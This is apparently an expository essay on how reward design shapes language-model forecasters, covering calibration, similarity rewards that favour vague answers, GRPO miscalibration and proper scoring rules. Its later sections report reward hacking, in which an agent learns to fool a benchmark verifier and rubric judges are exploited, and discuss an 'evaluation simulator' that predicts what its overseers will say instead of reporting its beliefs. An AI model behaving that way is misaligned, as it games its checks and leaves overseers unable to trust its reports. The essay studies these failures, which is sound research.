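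Across ten sampled forecasts for each of the 302 test questions, the model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. Almost all of the difference came from confident forecasts. When the model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. Below 50%, its stated confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

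The stated confidence contains roughly as much information as the probe found, but in an exaggerated form. Given one right and one wrong forecast drawn at random, both the stated confidence and the probe's are higher for the right one about 76% of the time. The two rank forecasts equally well and differ mainly in scale, which suggests that the probe's advantage comes from correcting the exaggeration rather than from detecting unstated doubt in the model. A buyer with enough resolved forecasts could get most of that advantage from a table that converts "93%" to 70% and "75%" to 44%.

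The probe's output and the stated confidence also tend to move together. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article from the prompt in 1,303 tests and inserted a misleading one in another 489. Across all these tests, a similar probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated confidence 84% of the time. The correlation between the sizes of the two changes was 0.57, so the changes matched more in direction than in size.

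The gap was much wider in two general-purpose models that the researchers had not trained to forecast. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the calibration error was 0.287 for stated confidence and 0.054 for a probe. For GLM-4.5-Air, the errors were 0.255 and 0.102. Training to forecast may have brought stated confidence closer to what the activations support, but the models and prompts differ too much to be sure.

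### What one answer and one number leave out

A forecaster who believes the chances are 40% raise, 35% cut and 25% hold reports "raise, 40%", and so does one who believes they are 40% raise, 21% cut and 39% hold. The buyer can't tell the two forecasters apart, just as when rewards are based on similarity.

The omission matters most when many answers are plausible. OpenForecaster 8B was right on 33% of its test questions, so two-thirds of the time it did not report a probability for the true answer. Chandak and colleagues derive their score by treating the probability of every unreported answer as zero, and say in a footnote that this is "technically incorrect".

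The model's internal computation contains more information than its report. Sarfati and colleagues skipped the reasoning step in Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a larger model from the same family, and read off the probabilities of the possible answers directly. They found probability spread across several plausible candidates. When the model was allowed to reason, it concentrated its probability on the leading candidate for about two-thirds of questions. A buyer with access to the model could ask for these probabilities, but they measure how likely the model is to write an answer, which may differ from how likely it believes the answer is to be true. When the model's immediate answer was wrong, the right one was usually not among the candidates.

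A buyer can also recover the other answers by running the model many times and collecting the confidence attached to each distinct answer. If only one answer can be right, these confidences should add up to no more than 100%. Damani and colleagues found totals close to 100% on the kind of question used in training, but above 100% on unfamiliar ones. Each confidence was trained separately, and nothing in the reward makes them consistent with one another.

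When the possible outcomes can be listed, the buyer can ask for the probability of each one. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to search for news and report a probability for every listed outcome of prediction-market questions, with the ordinary Brier score as the reward. On 230 later events, the model's average Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better). Assigning equal probabilities to all outcomes would have scored 0.771. This reward needs no judge and elicits the model's whole belief. But every outcome had to be listed beforehand, and the training set had 1,028 events, about a fiftieth of the number of questions Chandak and colleagues generated from news.

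As a middle course, the buyer could let the forecaster list as many answers as she likes, each with its own confidence, and pay her c − (u − c)² for each one. Our forecaster would list all three decisions and expect 0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.0625 = 0.345, the same as her expected Brier score when the buyer supplies the list. She has a reason to include every outcome she considers possible. However, she could also profit from duplicates. "The bank will raise rates" and "the bank will increase rates" would each earn an expected 0.16, so the judge would have to compare her answers with one another and merge those that mean the same. Chandak and colleagues leave scoring several guesses to future work.

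They also exclude longer forecasts, because it is unclear how to grade them. A buyer could ask the forecaster to break a long forecast into separate claims and attach a probability to each. But if the forecaster chooses the claims, she can write "the bank will publish a statement, 100%" and earn the full reward for it. The buyer could subtract the reward she would have earned by stating the claim's base rate b as her probability. Her expected reward is then (q − b)², so she earns nothing for telling the buyer what everyone knows. But someone still has to supply a base rate for every claim she might make, and the claims that earned the most would include those whose base rates the buyer had got wrong.

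## What does reinforcement learning do with a similarity reward?

The forecaster in the central bank example works out which text has the highest expected pay and submits it. A language model in training doesn't do this calculation. It has a *policy*, π, which gives its probability of producing each possible answer, and the training algorithm adjusts those probabilities according to the rewards that sampled answers earn.

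Suppose that before training, a model answers "raise" 40% of the time, "cut" 35% and "hold" 25%, matching its belief. Each answer leaves out the model's uncertainty, but a buyer can estimate the belief by running the model a few hundred times and counting the answers. This no longer works after the model is trained on similarity.

### All the probability goes to one text

The policy's average reward is

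Σ π(r) × A(r), summed over the possible texts r,

where A(r) is the expected similarity of text r to the outcome, as before. This sum is linear in the policy. Moving one percentage point of probability from "raise" to the vague text adds 0.0003 to the average reward, whether it is the first point to move or the last. The best policy therefore puts all its probability on the similarity-maximising report. In the example, a policy that follows the belief averages 0.551, while one that always writes the vague text averages 0.60.

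A simplified training step multiplies each text's probability by exp(ηA(r)), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Each step multiplies the ratio of the vague text's probability to that of "raise" by the same factor, which is greater than 1, so the ratio grows without limit. After enough steps, the model produces the vague text in all of a hundred runs. If the model never writes the vague text, the probability of "raise" approaches 1 instead, and a buyer who counted the answers would wrongly conclude that the model was certain of a raise.

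Using match verdicts as the reward has the same effect. A(r) is then the probability that r is right, so training pushes the model to name the most likely outcome every time. Asking the model for a confidence preserves the uncertainty because the answer includes it. A model that always answers "raise, 40%" still gives the buyer its 40% confidence in a raise.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, used verdicts of this kind to train models on ordinary web text. The model reads part of a document, reasons about it and predicts the next sentence, and a judge returns 1 if the prediction means the same as the real text and 0 if not. Comparing the prediction with only the next sentence proved too strict, because the model might write several sentences at once. So the team showed the judge several of the following sentences and asked whether the prediction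 matched the opening of that passage. This stopped the judge from rejecting good predictions for their length, but it also lets the model choose how much to predict, and a shorter prediction commits it to less. The training raised scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 77.8 to 80.8, for example. But the reward does not encourage the model to keep its predictions spread over all the sentences that might plausibly come next.

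### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Designers often subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model's policy, π₀. The training objective becomes

Σ π(r) × A(r) − β × KL(π, π₀),

where KL is the divergence used earlier to compare a reading with a belief, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Let π* be the policy with

π*(r) ∝ π₀(r) × exp(A(r)/β).

Substituting this into the objective gives a constant minus β × KL(π, π*). The divergence is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the optimum. The table shows π* for a model that starts by choosing each of the four texts with equal probability.

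| Text | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bank will adjust policy to the data" | 25% | 26% | 35% | 95% | names none |
| "The bank will raise rates" | 25% | 25% | 26% | 5% | 40% |
| "The bank will hold rates" | 25% | 25% | 21% | 0.6% | 25% |
| "The bank will cut rates" | 25% | 24% | 17% | 0.1% | 35% |

No value of β makes the frequencies of the model's answers match its belief. "Hold" has a higher expected similarity than "cut", so the model ends up answering "hold" more often at every β, although it considers "hold" less likely.

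Starting from an honest model doesn't help much. If the model starts at 40, 35 and 25% and never writes the vague text, a β of 0.1 changes its answers to 48% raise, 28% cut and 24% hold, and a β of 0.01 increases "raise" to 91%. Only a penalty heavy enough to prevent any learning would keep its answers matching its original belief. If the honest model writes the vague text even 1% of the time, training increases that share to about 32% with a β of 0.01 and 91% with a β of 0.005.

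In principle, a buyer could recover the belief by using the ratios π(r)/π₀(r) to calculate how the texts' expected similarities differ, then combining those differences with the similarity table. But at a β of 0.01, the buyer would need thousands of samples to tell 0.6% from 0.1%, and would have to assume that training had reached the exact optimum.

The penalty does less damage with a proper reward. Take the rain forecast with a belief of 70%, a Brier reward and a model that starts by stating every percentage equally often. At a β of 0.01, the optimum is a bell curve centred on 70% with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The answers become noisy, but they still centre on the belief. (A starting model that usually said 50% would pull them towards 50%.)

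### Adding a term for diversity

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, trained models with a reward that keeps the probability spread out. Their method is called *energy-based fine-tuning*. For each prompt, the model writes several completions, and a frozen copy of the starting model turns each one into an embedding, whose entries are its *features*. Similarity is the inner product of two embeddings. Each completion earns

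2 × [similarity to the reference text] − 2 × [average similarity to the model's other completions].

This is the kernel score from earlier, rearranged so that each sample gets its own reward. The second part, the diversity term, makes a text less rewarding as it becomes more common, so the average reward is no longer linear in the policy.

With the central bank's similarity table, the average reward for each text depends on what the model currently writes.

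| Text sampled | Model always writes the vague text | Model always writes "raise" | Model samples from its belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Raise" | −0.06 | −0.86 | 0 |
| "Cut" | −0.14 | +0.66 | 0 |
| "Hold" | −0.10 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Vague text | −0.80 | 0 | 0 |

A model that always writes the vague text gets a lower reward for it than it would for any of the other three, so training moves the model away from the vague text. When the model samples from its belief, every text is exactly as similar to the likely outcomes as to the model's other answers. Every text's average reward is then zero, so training does not tend to change the model. The buyer can again learn the belief by running the model many times.

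Jelassi and colleagues note that the reward is strictly proper if the features are rich enough to give every policy a different average, and they hypothesise that their features come close. Some policies must still share an average, though, because there are far more possible completions than features, even at eight tokens.

The experiments also depart from the theory. Jelassi and colleagues rescale the features using the model's own completions, a step called whitening, so the similarity measure changes with the forecaster's samples. The proof of honesty doesn't cover such a measure, and they acknowledge that training with it doesn't minimise any explicit loss.

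### What happened in translation

Jelassi and colleagues compared their reward with BLEU, which scores a translation by how many words and short phrases it shares with a reference. They trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, on 100,000 pairs of sentences. *Cross-entropy* measures how little probability the model gives to the reference translations, so lower is better. COMET is a learned measure of translation quality, and higher is better.

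| Training | Cross-entropy | COMET, one sample | COMET, best of 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.870 | 0.611 | 0.745 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on references | 1.782 | 0.696 | 0.795 |
| BLEU as the reward | 2.454 | 0.691 | 0.761 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 1.670 | 0.713 | 0.795 |

BLEU training improved individual translations but lowered the probability the model gave to human translations. A linear reward should produce this pattern, because the model gains nothing by keeping probability on good alternatives. Even when scored by BLEU, the BLEU-trained model only matched the energy-based one on single samples (both 0.194), and it scored lower on the best of sixteen samples (0.248 against 0.283). Its best-of-sixteen score also fell in the second half of training, which Jelassi and colleagues attribute to less varied samples.

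The evidence for lost variety is not clear-cut, though. Taking the best of sixteen samples raised the COMET score by 0.134 for the starting model, 0.070 after BLEU training and 0.082 after energy-based training, so the two trained models differ only slightly on this measure. The BLEU-trained model also often kept writing after finishing the translation, adding lists of versions in other languages. The paper's appendix gives different cross-entropies for the same task, but they still rise after BLEU training (from 2.567 to 3.225) and fall after energy-based training (to 2.399).

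A yes-or-no reward also raised cross-entropy. When Jelassi and colleagues rewarded a model for code that passed every test, its cross-entropy on the reference solutions rose from 0.338 to 0.774. Energy-based fine-tuning lowered it to 0.207 and produced code that passed tests about as often.

Multiplying the diversity term by any factor below 1 makes the reward improper. In the central bank example, the best policy writes the vague text 14% of the time with half the diversity term, 43% with a quarter of it, and always with none, when only similarity is left. In the experiments, cross-entropy fell steadily with the full diversity term but rose during training with half of it or none. Adding ordinary cross-entropy training at a weight of 0.1 made it fall about equally fast in all three cases. So a designer who wants to keep some preference for similarity may be able to limit the damage by also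 training on the outcome texts directly.

These experiments show that a diversity term can work in training, but they did not test it on forecasts. Samples for a forecast should differ in what happens, while translations of the same text differ mainly in wording. The training completions were also only four to eight tokens long, too short to describe most outcomes. A test on forecasts would need to check whether the model samples each outcome about as often as it occurs.

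### When the training algorithm changes the incentive

The training algorithm can undo the benefit of a proper reward. Many of the projects covered so far use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation can destroy calibration, though subtracting the average is harmless.

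GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards in a group of answers. All the answers in a group face the same outcome, so the spread depends on that outcome, and dividing by it gives each outcome a different weight. By Gneiting's result about weighted scores, the best report is then the one for a belief in which each outcome's probability has been multiplied by its weight. Suppose a model's answers to the rain question cluster around 70%. Their rewards spread out more when it stays dry than when it rains, so dividing by the spread shrinks the updates from dry days. If the answers are close together, the weights for rain and dry weather are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3. Multiplying the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 by these weights gives odds of 0.49 to 0.09, which makes 84% the best report. Once the answers cluster around 84%, the same calculation gives 93%, and the reports keep climbing towards certainty.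 The numbers are the same for the log score and the Brier score.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this in practice in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They used the log score, which is strictly proper, on 10,000 invented yes-or-no questions with known probabilities. Under standard GRPO, the model learned to state the lowest probability available, 1%, whenever the true probability was below one half, and the highest, 99%, whenever it was above. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments to predict whether switching off a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

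A designer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem, because on both tasks the models' forecasts fell on the correct side of one half about equally often.

### Proper rewards that teach different things

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) left out the division and the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that only the scoring rule would shape the incentive. They trained versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with five strictly proper rewards on 7,076 yes-or-no questions drawn from news events, and tested each version on 965 other questions.

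All five rewards have the same best report, but they weight errors differently across the probability range. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts the most on errors near 50%. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the forecast, treated as a vector of two probabilities.

| Reward | Brier penalty (lower is better) | Calibration error |
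|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

Training with Beta(8,8) barely improved calibration. Its reward changes very little when a forecast moves from 10% to 5%, and only 28.5% of the test questions resolved to yes, so training probably did little to teach the model the low probabilities that many questions needed.

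The smaller differences may be noise, because each reward had only one main training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier versions three times each, the log version had a slightly better average Brier penalty, reversing the original order. Its calibration error averaged 0.043, compared with 0.066 for the Brier version, but results from individual runs overlapped. The comparison also used the same number of training steps for each reward but not the same amount of computation, since average answer length ranged from 363 tokens with the spherical reward to 2,692 with Beta(8,8).

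A designer choosing a kernel score should expect similar differences. Even a strictly proper rule gives a weak training signal if it scores the honest report only slightly better than an even spread, as the kernel score did in the central bank example.

### Learning from one outcome at a time

A proper scoring rule favours honest forecasts on average, but training uses only one outcome per question. If the chance of rain is 70%, then 30% of the time the highest reward in the group goes to the answer most confident that it would stay dry.

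*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* measures the effect of this randomness with arithmetic problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. One version of a small model got a higher reward the closer its answer was to the right number. Another was rewarded for closeness to either 100 or 0, drawn at random with the right number as the percentage chance of drawing 100. Squared error is proper, so both versions had the same best answer. After 512 examples, the first was right about 75% of the time and the second 65%. A model rewarded only for the format of its answers reached about 67.5%, so the second version learned nothing useful from the random outcomes. In a separate experiment on real questions that had already resolved, models learned to answer 50% every time.

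These experiments used GRPO with the division. According to a note added to the thesis in October 2026, this weakens the thesis's results on learning from outcomes. But the division pushes forecasts away from 50%, so it doesn't readily explain why the models settled there. Noise and small training runs are more likely causes. Turtel and colleagues also trained on single outcomes, but with a much larger model and more questions, and the model's forecasts improved. So single outcomes can be enough, at least for yes-or-no questions.

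Noise in the reward also slows the learning of bad habits such as vagueness. The vague text earns 0.03 more than "raise" on average, but the reward for "raise" has a standard deviation of about 0.36. A training run would need about 140 similar questions before the average advantage equalled one standard error. A short run might therefore leave a model fairly specific even though vague text earns more on average, and a designer could mistake this for evidence that the reward was safe.

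### Which flaws training finds

Models learn to exploit judges that compare their work with a reference. *Gaia2* (2026) presents a benchmark for agents, with a verifier that checks an agent's actions against reference actions. In reinforcement learning experiments, an agent learned to produce outputs that made an early version of the verifier's language model judge accept wrong answers. The researchers stopped this by adding another check.

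*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce an exploit only if the model produces it and the judge rewards it. Before training, only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers fell into any of 14 known families of exploits. But rare exploits can still spread, because on a hard question, an exploit that the judge accepts may be the only answer in its group to receive any reward, so training reinforces it strongly.

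The untrained Qwen2.5 models in IdeaForecastBench already wrote broad forecasts by default, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to discover vagueness by luck. If a judge rewards broad forecasts, a model like these will produce plenty of them from the first training step.

A stronger judge reduces the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges scored answers against lists of criteria instead of reference texts. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, rewards rose sharply while scores from a panel of stronger judges improved much less. The trained model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rewards and the panel's scores rose together, and the HealthBench score was still improving when training ended. The stronger judge removed most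 of the gap between reward and quality in those runs, but it would not remove the incentive to hedge under a similarity reward, because that incentive doesn't depend on the judge's errors.

### An honest optimum and an honest model

A proper reward makes honest reports the best ones on questions the buyer can score, but it does not guarantee that a trained model will be honest on other questions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally analyzes this difficulty, studying how to train a system to report its beliefs about facts its trainers cannot observe.

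In one example from Friedl and colleagues, a model labels computer code as correct or incorrect, and a human engineer provides the feedback. Suppose the engineer is right about every piece of code used in training. Two policies then earn full reward. One labels the code as the model believes it to be, and the other, which they call an *evaluation simulator*, predicts what the engineer would say. The policies differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training set contained no such code.

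Their main theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. It also assumes that the training method does not favor any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others. Training may then produce the evaluation simulator instead of the honest agent, though the theorem does not establish how likely this is. A second theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes need not have this effect, since the agent cannot predict them.

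The indifference assumption is the most questionable one, because real training methods favour some solutions over others, such as those that are simpler or closer to what the starting model already does. An evaluation simulator needs a model of the evaluator as well as of the world, so honesty might be the easier policy to learn. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people believe, which could make people easy to simulate. The theorem does not settle which policy training would favour, so a designer who relies on a bias towards honesty needs separate evidence that it exists.

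Other assumptions make the problem easier than it is. The agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, every question refers clearly to one of them, and the agent is never wrong about what it observes. The second theorem also assumes that the agent's answers don't affect the facts, which may not be true of a widely read forecast.

Friedl and colleagues explain that their problem differs from the design of scoring rules in two ways. Designers of scoring rules take as given that the forecaster wants the payment, and they reward her for honesty. Training instead shapes the model's goal, and the aim is a model that stays honest even without a reward. Forecasters judged by scoring rules also usually report probabilities, whereas Friedl and colleagues consider a system that asserts one answer, and they call it honest if it considers that answer the most likely. They cite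 Heinrich's proof about the mode, but it doesn't cover finite lists of answers, so rewarding true answers can still encourage honest ones in their setting.

Forecasting avoids part of the problem because the outcome eventually becomes public. A program can apply the Brier score to a yes-or-no event using only what it can observe. But a language model that scores written forecasts has to judge things it can't observe, and its errors are often predictable, as the rewriting tests showed. We should expect a capable forecaster trained on such scores to write what the judge will reward, as the second theorem describes.

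Even with perfect scoring, the buyer can train only on questions that resolve in time. Turtel and colleagues' questions had horizons of 7 to 90 days. A model could learn either to report its beliefs or to predict what journalists will report within three months, and it would earn the same reward either way. The two policies might give different answers about an event fifty years away, or about one that no newspaper will cover. The theorem applies to training that depends only on the model's behaviour, so feedback based on its internal activations might avoid this problem. But a probe trained on resolved questions, like Sarfati and colleagues' probe, could also have learned to predict what gets reported.
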